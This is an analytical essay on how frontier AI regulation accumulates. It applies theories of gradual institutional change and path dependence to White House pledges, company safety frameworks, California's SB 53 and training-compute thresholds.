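# How frontier AI rules accumulate, and whether early choices bind later ones

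## How rules build up, and how to tell whether early ones bind later ones

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and almost all the rules for the companies that build them date from 2023 or later. By December 2026, a developer such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made voluntary pledges to the White House and publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act, with an attached code of practice, covers Anthropic's models. The company must also keep track of federal executive orders, a newer White House accord and duties to bring in outside auditors. Few of these measures replaced an earlier one.

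Political scientists had already described this pattern in older institutions. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) opens with the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Labour never did, though it had chances. Instead, successive governments kept the chamber but changed its character in steps. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one sharply reduced the number of hereditary peers in 2000.

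A history like that raises the question of what kind of change each step was, and the harder question of whether the early steps limited the later ones or merely came before them.

### Four modes of change

Mahoney and Thelen sort gradual change into four modes, and the sorting turns on what happens to the old rule.

Displacement means that a new rule replaces an old one. This can happen abruptly, as in a revolution, or over decades. In China and Cuba, for example, market institutions compete with state-run ones, which wear away as more people switch to the market. Layering means adding new rules alongside old ones without removing them. For example, a legislature might add a voucher option to a school system and leave everything else alone. The addition can look small, but if enough families take the vouchers, neighbourhood schools and their local financing become harder to sustain, so the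 old rules remain but no longer have the same effect.

Drift and conversion change what a rule does without changing its text. A rule drifts when its effect changes because the world around it has changed. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed dominant partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there, so a rural vote came to count for more. Conversion happens when people deliberately put an existing rule or body to a new purpose. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and over a long period new leaders turned it into a community organisation.

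To sort rule changes roughly, we therefore need to know only whether anyone removed old text and whether anyone added new text. Telling drift from conversion takes more judgement, because an agency that enforces a rule loosely may be neglecting it (drift) or quietly using it for something else (conversion).

In Mahoney and Thelen's account, the likely mode of change depends on whether defenders of the status quo can veto changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rule. Defenders may be able to veto changes because they are powerful or because the process has many points at which someone can block a change.

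| | Little discretion in enforcement | Much discretion in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto players | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto players | Displacement | Conversion |

Where vetoes are strong and a rule leaves little leeway, reformers can neither repeal it nor bend it, so they add to it. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but not from adding voluntary supplementary ones. Strong vetoes with loose enforcement favour drift, because a veto can block repeal but can't make anyone maintain the rule. American workplace-safety law has had very different results under different presidents, depending on how vigorously the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforced it.

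If vetoes are weak, reformers replace a tight rule but tend to convert a loose one, keeping it in place while using it for a different purpose. In France, a Socialist government passed the Auroux laws of 1981 to strengthen trade unions. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to build firm-level forms of worker representation that competed with the unions, which ended up weaker.

The drift cell is the least convincing of the four. It fits the workplace-safety case, where slack enforcement caused the drift, but not Mahoney and Thelen's own example of the Japanese districts, since a seat count leaves officials almost nothing to interpret. A rule with a fixed number can drift precisely because nobody has the discretion to adjust the number. The matrix is probably more useful for predicting what reformers will try than for classifying what has already happened.

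### Increasing returns

Path dependence is the claim that early rules bind later ones, which none of the four modes implies. People use the term loosely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, separates a broad sense, in which earlier events affect later ones, from Margaret Levi's narrower one, in which "the costs of reversal are very high" once a country has started down a track. The broad sense is almost always true and so explains little. In the narrow sense, each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely because the benefits of staying grow relative to those of the alternatives, which economists call increasing returns.

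The economist Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson draws on, traced increasing returns in technology to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Another economist, Douglass North, argued that all four also affect institutions, and examples in regulation are fairly easy to find. A government that has paid to set up a licensing office gets more from using it again than from starting another. Company and agency staff who have worked with one kind of report for five years handle it well and would handle a new kind badly. Coordination matters when a rule is worth more because neighbouring jurisdictions have the same one, as with railway gauges. And a company that expects a certain standard to win will prepare for it, which makes that standard more likely to win.

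Pierson expects these effects to be stronger in politics than in markets, because political competition only weakly weeds out bad institutions, politicians have short time horizons, and political institutions usually favour the status quo to begin with.

### The Pólya urn, with numbers

The usual model of increasing returns is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour.

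The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4 and a third to 4/5. If the first three draws had all been black, the chance of red would be 1/5. Late draws change the chance far less. In an urn with 50 balls of each colour, one more red raises the chance of red from 50% to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

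In the long run, the share of red balls settles on a random value. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the distribution of that value. If the urn starts with *a* red and *b* black balls, the final share *x* has a density proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1−*x*)^(*b*−1). With one ball of each colour, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For example, the urn is as likely to end up less than 10% red as between 45% and 55% red.

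The same formula shows how much the first draws affect the outcome. After one red draw, the urn behaves like a new urn that starts with two red balls and one of the other color. Red's long-run share, *x*, then has density 2*x*, so red ends up in the majority with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. That probability rises to 7/8 after two straight reds and 15/16 after three.

Pierson concludes from this model that sequence is crucial. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects that only the totals matter, not the order of the draws. Three reds followed by a black have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. A black followed by three reds has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Both histories leave four reds and two blacks in the urn, so the odds are identical from then on. Page seems to be right about the urn. Early draws influence later ones, but once those have happened, only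 the count affects future draws. Order does matter for laws, because a pledge can shape a statute's wording only if it comes before the statute.

In the plain urn, both colours keep turning up forever, so it isn't really a model of lock-in either, although economists have used that word for it. For one colour to take over completely, the reinforcement has to be stronger. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour with *x* balls is proportional to some weight W(*x*) instead of *x* itself. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) recounts Rubin's theorem that if the sum 1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + … is finite, then after some point only one colour is ever drawn. Plain proportional drawing fails this condition because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Squared weights meet it, and with three reds and one black they turn odds of 3 to 1 into odds of 9 to 1.

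A force that opposes the reinforcement, even weakly, has the opposite effect. In a variant due to Bernard Friedman, each draw adds many balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other. Pemantle notes that even adding 1,000 of the drawn colour and one of the other eventually brings the shares to half and half. But a short calculation shows that the average effect of an early lead then halves only when the number of draws has grown by a factor of about 2^500. If each draw instead adds three balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the effect halves each time the number of draws quadruples. How far early choices bind therefore depends on how strong the reinforcement is compared with whatever opposes it, and on the length of time considered, so finding increasing returns isn't enough to establish it.

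### Lock-in and mere persistence

A rule can last for years without being locked in. Suppose a state makes companies file safety reports on form A, and form B would save everyone concerned a total of $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years. Switching would cost $4 million in new software and retraining in the first year, leaving a net gain of $6 million. If the state keeps form A because the committee is busy or nobody has raised the matter, the form persists even though switching would be worth the cost.

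By year six, companies, auditors and four neighbouring states have all built their systems around form A. Switching would still bring in $10 million over the next five years, but the cost of switching has risen to $14 million, so it would now lose $4 million. Lock-in means that switching costs more than it would gain, as it does here.

Form A can lock in a state that acts alone even if all five states would gain by switching together. Suppose $8 million of the $14 million cost comes from no longer matching the neighbours. A state that switched alone would pay $14 million for a gain of $10 million, but if all five switched together, each would pay $6 million for the same gain.

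The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that this sort of lock-in matters much. They argued that it makes little sense to call an outcome inefficient if nobody could have known better at the time. They added that when people can see a better long-run option, patents, property rights and capital markets let investors profit from backing it. Pierson replies that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital on its future benefits. That seems right for the five states, where no investor would collect the $4 million that each state would net from a joint move. But the states could still agree to move, and an account of lock-in should include the reason they haven't.

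### Four questions for any case

A claim that an early rule binds later ones has to survive four questions.

1. Were alternatives open at the start? If only one option was ever feasible, the early choice decided nothing.
2. Was the choice contingent? That is, could small or accidental events have tipped it another way, or was one option going to win on its merits?
3. What mechanism reproduces the choice? Someone has to be able to name it and point to it at work.
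4. What has reversal cost? The best evidence comes from places that tried it. A cheap and quick repeal counts heavily against lock-in.

American health insurance shows how to apply these questions. In Jacob Hacker's history, which Page retells, Roosevelt pushed for both pension insurance and national health care but got only the pensions, so national health care was a real alternative. Wage controls in the Second World War then stopped firms from raising pay but not benefits, and firms competed for workers by offering health insurance. The controls were imposed for wartime reasons, which makes the outcome look contingent. Unions and workers came to expect the benefit, and a health-care system grew up that catered to firms and made individual plans less attractive. This gives at least one mechanism by which the arrangement reinforced itself, but proving lock-in would also require an estimate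 of what it would cost to move people off employers' plans.

Page uses the case to argue that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run. Any constraint that shuts out rivals can make it matter, as when easy profits from oil destroy a country's incentive to develop other industries. Answering the third question therefore means looking for what an early rule crowded out as well as what it made more attractive.

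### Similar rules without path dependence

Rules can also look alike because the same people shaped them. On most technical subjects, a small number of specialists advise governments and a small number of companies lobby them. If the same specialists or companies bring the same problem and much the same draft to one legislature after another, the laws will resemble each other even if the first law put no pressure on later legislatures.

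One of Page's urn models shows why it is hard to tell whether early events decided an outcome. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely to come up again, but the effect is much stronger for brown than for maroon, so the urn fills with brown every time. Early luck doesn't decide the result, though an observer who saw reinforcement at every draw and one colour everywhere would naturally conclude that it did. Page also considers the westward expansion of the United States. Where settlers went in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years, yet people from Ohio would probably have reached California even without the gold strike.

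These examples reflect a general result called the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed odds of moving between them, and some route from each state to every other, its long-run distribution is the same wherever it began. So anyone who thinks an early rule will bind permanently has to say which condition fails. For instance, an alternative may have become unreachable, or the early choice may have changed the odds. Page also cautions that convergence can take so long that the prediction is meaningless, which matters in a field whose oldest rules are about three years old.

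An early law bound a later one if the later one would have looked substantially different had the earlier one never passed. This can't be tested directly, so the evidence is indirect. Copied wording shows that the drafters had seen the earlier text, but not that departing from it would have had any disadvantage. Much better evidence is a legislature that gave up a rule it wanted because of the earlier one, or that departed from the earlier rule and was worse off as a result. Shared advisers become a more plausible explanation when places with nothing to gain from matching each other adopt the same rule at about the same time with the same people advising them. Both explanations can hold at once, since advisers help spread expectations about a standard.

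### Plastic institutions and observable signs

Capoccia argues in *When do institutions “bite”?* that theories of gradual change make institutions too plastic. If any stable text may conceal drift or conversion, these theories cannot account for the ordinary case in which a rule stays the same and shapes what people do. Institutions then become tools that powerful people reshape at will. Capoccia finds the opposite fault in theories of path dependence, which explain stability but attribute change to shocks from outside.

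Capoccia's remedy is to ask when the people who run an institution can resist pressure from below. Two conditions stand out. One is that the categories in a rule have become so entrenched in the wider culture that defying or reinterpreting them brings disapproval. The other is that incumbents control the timing of reform, so they can wait until the public has lost interest and the coalition for change has broken up. Both are possible answers to the third question, and a switching-cost calculation like the one for form A would leave out both.

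Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, find that work on drift, conversion and layering has not produced clear empirical indicators, and they propose observable ones. For AI rules, one possible indicator is a repeal clause, whose presence or absence separates displacement from layering. Conversion should show up in new guidance, a first enforcement case or a budget line that uses an old power for a new purpose. Evidence of drift would be an unchanged text alongside a measurable change in whom or what it covers, ideally with some record that officials noticed and left the text alone.

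### Coherence, consistency and congruence

Whether accumulated rules fit together is a separate question from whether they bind. *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (Howlett and Rayner, 2013) divides fit into coherence, consistency and congruence. A government's goals are coherent if it can pursue them together. Its tools are consistent if they reinforce rather than undermine each other, and congruent if they match the goals.

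An example from forestry shows the differences. A ministry's goals are incoherent if it wants to protect habitat and also to harvest more of the same trees to create mill jobs. Its tools are inconsistent if it gives loggers strict orders while also seeking their voluntary cooperation, since each approach tends to undermine the other. Its goal and tool are incongruent if it wants only to protect habitat but subsidizes every log.

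Howlett and Rayner expect layering to damage coherence and consistency in particular. Existing tools acquire defenders, called instrument constituencies, who will often accept an addition as long as nobody changes the tool they defend. Each round then adds whatever is politically possible, and nobody has to check it against what is already there. The risk with conversion is that officials use old tools for a goal the designers did not have in mind, even though the tools may still work well enough with one another.

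## From voluntary pledges to company safety frameworks that the law enforces

In July 2023, the Biden White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, using both internal and outside testers, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, ways to mark AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments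 until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The pledge didn't require companies to write down what they would do if a test came out badly. Anthropic did that two months later, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it didn't yet know what such models would need. As late as 2025, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment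 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies pledged in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to each publish a safety framework. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. The summit therefore mostly spread the leading companies' existing practice to the rest of the industry. By late 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

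### Two sets of scores

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their 2023 promises, so it is hard to know if they did. To find out, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. They gave a company a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence that the company had met it.

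The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The weakest area was security for model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. For both reasons, the 17% figure is probably too harsh. We also can't tell from the scores what difference the pledge made. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they may well have done most of these things without the pledge.

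*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The low scores are unsurprising, because the practice is young and the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the best existing commitments add up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Lack of know-how can't explain much of that gap, since banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors.

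None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and nine had nothing on searching for unknown risks. All 12 scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Stelling and colleagues rated documents rather than conduct, so a company could keep every promise in a framework that scores 8%. Weak frameworks matter more once a law punishes companies for breaking them, because the state can then enforce only what the company wrote.

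### How the state enforces a company's own text

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law to enforce companies' safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the European regulator a framework. California's mechanism has four steps.

1. The statute requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, in the words of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.
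2. The company writes it. It has to cover certain subjects, such as the thresholds at which it would consider a capability dangerous and the mitigations it would then apply, but it chooses the thresholds and the mitigations.
3. If the company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring such a case, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) points out.
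4. The company can change the framework. It must review the text at least once a year, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), and when it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Under these laws, each company writes its own safety rules and can be fined for breaking them. This spared legislators from having to define safe frontier AI development, which nobody could have done with much confidence in 2025, but it let each company limit what it could be fined for. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to test its models "regularly" and then goes eight months without testing them, a court would have to decide whether it broke its promise.

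### The incentive to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a company commits to testing its best model every three months and has a one-in-five chance of missing each deadline. It would miss 0.8 deadlines a year on average, so at the maximum penalty of $1 million per miss, it would expect to pay $800,000 a year in fines. If it promised to test "regularly" instead, it could run the same tests and expect to pay almost nothing.

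Even before any fines existed, Anthropic loosened specific commitments after missing them. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. In the next version, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer. It explained that the short interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that evaluation science couldn't yet support a precise figure. Both reasons are sensible. But a company that had promised only to test "as appropriate" would have had no such failures to admit, and one of the lessons Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

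Other companies loosened their wording too. Between February and August 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues, Elon Musk's xAI changed "would" to "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so companies evidently loosen their commitments even without the threat of a fine, although xAI may have anticipated the law. Whether fines make companies even vaguer is an open question. Scoring the 2026 frameworks against the same 65 criteria would help answer it.

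Supporters of the law have a reasonable reply. Anthropic (2025), endorsing the bill, argued that without it competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that binding everyone removes the advantage of doing so. Publication lets outsiders compare successive versions, which is how Stelling and colleagues noticed xAI's use of "may". Companies must justify changes in writing, and the minimum contents prevent them from leaving out thresholds altogether. The penalties also apply to false and misleading statements.

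These safeguards work better against companies that stay silent than against companies that make vague commitments. The law probably enforces procedural commitments fairly well but substantive ones poorly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 commits the company to publish material changes within 30 days, to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to reassess the whole framework every 12 months. An attorney general could prove a breach of any of these largely by checking dates. OpenAI also undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it assesses that risk against its own tiers and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. To prove a breach of that commitment, the state would have to show that OpenAI's judgement was unreasonable or that it never made one.

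Late amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A smaller fine deters violations less, but it also gives companies less reason to write vague safety frameworks.

### One document for the state and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep two frameworks. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It put the plan in a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the RSP as a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic explained that the RSP would describe what it thought best practice should be, including where that went beyond the law.

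OpenAI did much the same five months later. Its Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the EU's code requires. It names only those two regimes, not New York's or Illinois's. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and covers practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The two kinds of document define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's legal framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses the statutory definition in its separate compliance document.

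Because of this split, the state mostly cannot enforce the more ambitious document, except perhaps where it contains a false statement. The penalty for breaking a framework applies to the document that the company has designated for the purpose. In a list of complaints that thezvi passes on in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the RSP, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

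Keeping two documents has some merit, because a company that faces no fine for missing a target is freer to set a demanding one. But it can also drop the target whenever it likes. In December 2025, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. About two months later, it abandoned its own best-known commitment. It published a long explanation, but did so by choice rather than under SB 53, because the commitment was part of a voluntary policy.

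The legal document isn't always the weaker one, though. Marchetti writes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework restores harmful manipulation as one of its four categories, most likely because the EU's code covers it. Its treatment of manipulation is limited so far. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no risk tiers for manipulation, and prefers to deal with it by monitoring models after release.

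### How the promises changed

Anthropic has revised its safety policy more often than any other company has, and it keeps a changelog that includes the reasons, so its record is the easiest to follow.

| Version | Weaker or gone | Stronger or new | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; no sixfold buffer | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Thorough tests matter more than frequent ones |
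| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | | Insider theft adds little to the risks at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, a public roadmap of goals | One company can't make the industry safe alone |
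| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Fewer employees see the unredacted risk reports | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews; the company must disclose redactions | Clearer definitions; tighter control of sensitive material |

The early revisions mostly replaced specific promises with general ones. The May 2025 change is the most awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the same month it first had to apply it.

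Version 3.0 was a rewrite, for which Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A proper laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were out before it finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

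The underlying collective action argument is that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when it has strong evidence that all its main competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it will match them. It may also pause in other cases. The rest of its plans are public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one of these goals, on finding ways around its own safeguards, in October 2026, nearly three months early.

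The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promise, and that breaking it made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. These views are compatible. Both assume that Anthropic would not have kept the promise once it became too burdensome. If so, the promise never did much to constrain a decision to go ahead. It did get some safeguards built while they were manageable. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop its filters for chemical and biological weapons content.

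The new policy got its first serious test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to AI's own work. Anthropic based the finding on the models it expects to build and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Under the current policy, the finding leads to security research, close monitoring of the company's own AI development, tests of how its models behave, and a risk report with outside review. The policy's much stricter measures, such as making sure that not even the chief executive could misuse the models, are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic won't commit to alone. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have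 raised the question of whether the company could keep training at all.

Anthropic had twice reworded this threshold earlier in the year. In July it excluded the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Such wording matters when the numbers are close to the threshold, which is a speedup by a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

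METR could make that comparison only because Anthropic had committed itself to a number. Google DeepMind used to give one too. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of the acceleration it was worried about, but version 3.0, from 2025, refers only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found several other changes in version 3.0 that lowered its score. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) as it learned more, and now says it "may" do so. It replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to the appropriate governance function. It can also now justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. It published no change log or reasons for these edits, so outsiders can't tell whether it had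 learned something or wanted more discretion.

OpenAI's record is mixed. An early version of its Preparedness Framework set up a workstream to look for new categories of risk, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored has no equivalent. However, OpenAI's 2026 legal framework commits the company to publishing the kind of reasons that Google DeepMind left out.

The clauses about competitors are the most worrying part of this history. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all tied some of their safeguards to what other developers do. If one of them lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any promise, which makes a further cut more likely. This is a form of increasing returns in which permission to do less accumulates. Such clauses can also raise standards, as with Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards. The risk of lower standards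 is still theoretical, since nobody has shown that a company cut a safeguard because a rival had.

### Whether the pledges delayed the statutes or supplied their text

There is good evidence that the statutes took their central idea from the voluntary frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other companies already followed. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as influential, but GovAI also describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The California law also uses the same if-then plan as the first RSP, requiring companies to define capability thresholds and the mitigations that go with them.

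However, California's SB 53 follows the form of the RSP without its most demanding promise, which is to stop if the risk is too high. The law requires a developer to publish how it handles catastrophic risk and to follow what it publishes.

The case that pledges delayed legislation is weaker. There is no sign that any legislature or governor held back because of them, though the order of events fits the argument that governments relaxed after companies told them in 2023 that they would behave responsibly until regulation arrived. The first American statute took effect only in 2026. But California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and the EU adopted its AI Act the same year, with the pledges in place. Anthropic itself blames slow federal action on a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth.

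The pledges may instead have affected what kind of statute passed. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts, and the bill that followed relied on disclosure. Anthropic contrasted it favourably with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Because several companies already had frameworks, legislators could impose a duty that those companies knew they could meet, and at least one of them supported it. A stricter law would have lacked this advantage. It's hard to say how much this mattered compared with ordinary lobbying.

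### Layering, conversion and drift

Most of this history is layering, since the Seoul commitments did not replace the White House ones and the statutes replaced neither. Wang and colleagues note that the Trump administration left the 2023 pledges alone when it rescinded the Biden executive order on AI. Companies also kept making pledges once there were statutes. Several signed a new White House accord in September 2026, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), set out both voluntary steps by the company and a proposal for legislation.

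SB 53 would have been a clear case of conversion if Anthropic and OpenAI had submitted their existing frameworks, because the state would then have been enforcing documents that the companies had written to guide themselves. They wrote new documents to comply with the law, so the result was another layer instead. Version 3.0 of the RSP, by contrast, is displacement, since Anthropic replaced one rule about pausing with another.

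The scope of the White House pledge has also drifted a little. The first seven signatories limited it to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model on the market in July 2023. When they signed, that meant only the next generation of the largest models. Read literally, the same words now cover a great many ordinary products.

Path dependence is plausible for the form of the rules. California had an alternative in SB 1047, which a single veto blocked, so the outcome looks fairly contingent. Companies also have a reason to want each new law to resemble the last, because they can adapt an existing framework with little extra work, as OpenAI did by using a single document for California and the EU. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the week after its legal framework, proposed building a federal law on the "emerging consensus" in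 the states. However, the same companies have been lobbying throughout, which could produce similar laws even if the earlier ones had no influence. No legislature has yet tried to drop the framework requirement, so nobody knows how hard it would be to reverse.

The substance of the promises can still change. Anthropic dropped the central commitment of the first framework in the field, and the consequence was criticism.

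## The training-compute threshold: a number copied from law to law

A law that holds developers to their safety frameworks also needs a rule for which developers it covers. In the EU, California, New York and Illinois, that rule starts with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the three states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Both figures date from late 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model.

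### What the number measures

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number done per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second. One chip running at that speed for a week would do 1.9 × 10^20 operations. About 53,000 chips would reach 10^25 in a week and 10^26 in ten weeks. Real training runs need more time or more chips, because no chip works at full speed throughout.

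A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training starts. The usual formula requires N, the number of parameters (learned numbers) that the model uses for each piece of text, and D, the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains the formula.

1. Processing one token takes about 2N operations.
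2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N.
3. Each token therefore costs 6N, and the whole run costs C = 6ND.

For a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only 36% of the American one, so EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model. To cross the American threshold with the same number of active parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

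Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this example. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, while a detailed calculation that includes the extra work of reading long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. The gap of about 6% matters only if a threshold falls inside it. If the EU's threshold were 4 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 would be below it by the formula and above it by the detailed calculation. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates based on the chips used can differ from the formula's result by a factor of up to two.

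### The case for a cheap first filter

A regulator wants to hear about a dangerous model before its release, and preferably before training ends, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. The developer already knows the training compute by then, and compute tracks capability reasonably well. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and models that predict better tend to do better on other tasks. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies could check a developer's compute figure without seeing its trade secrets, and that a high threshold spares small companies because compute is expensive.

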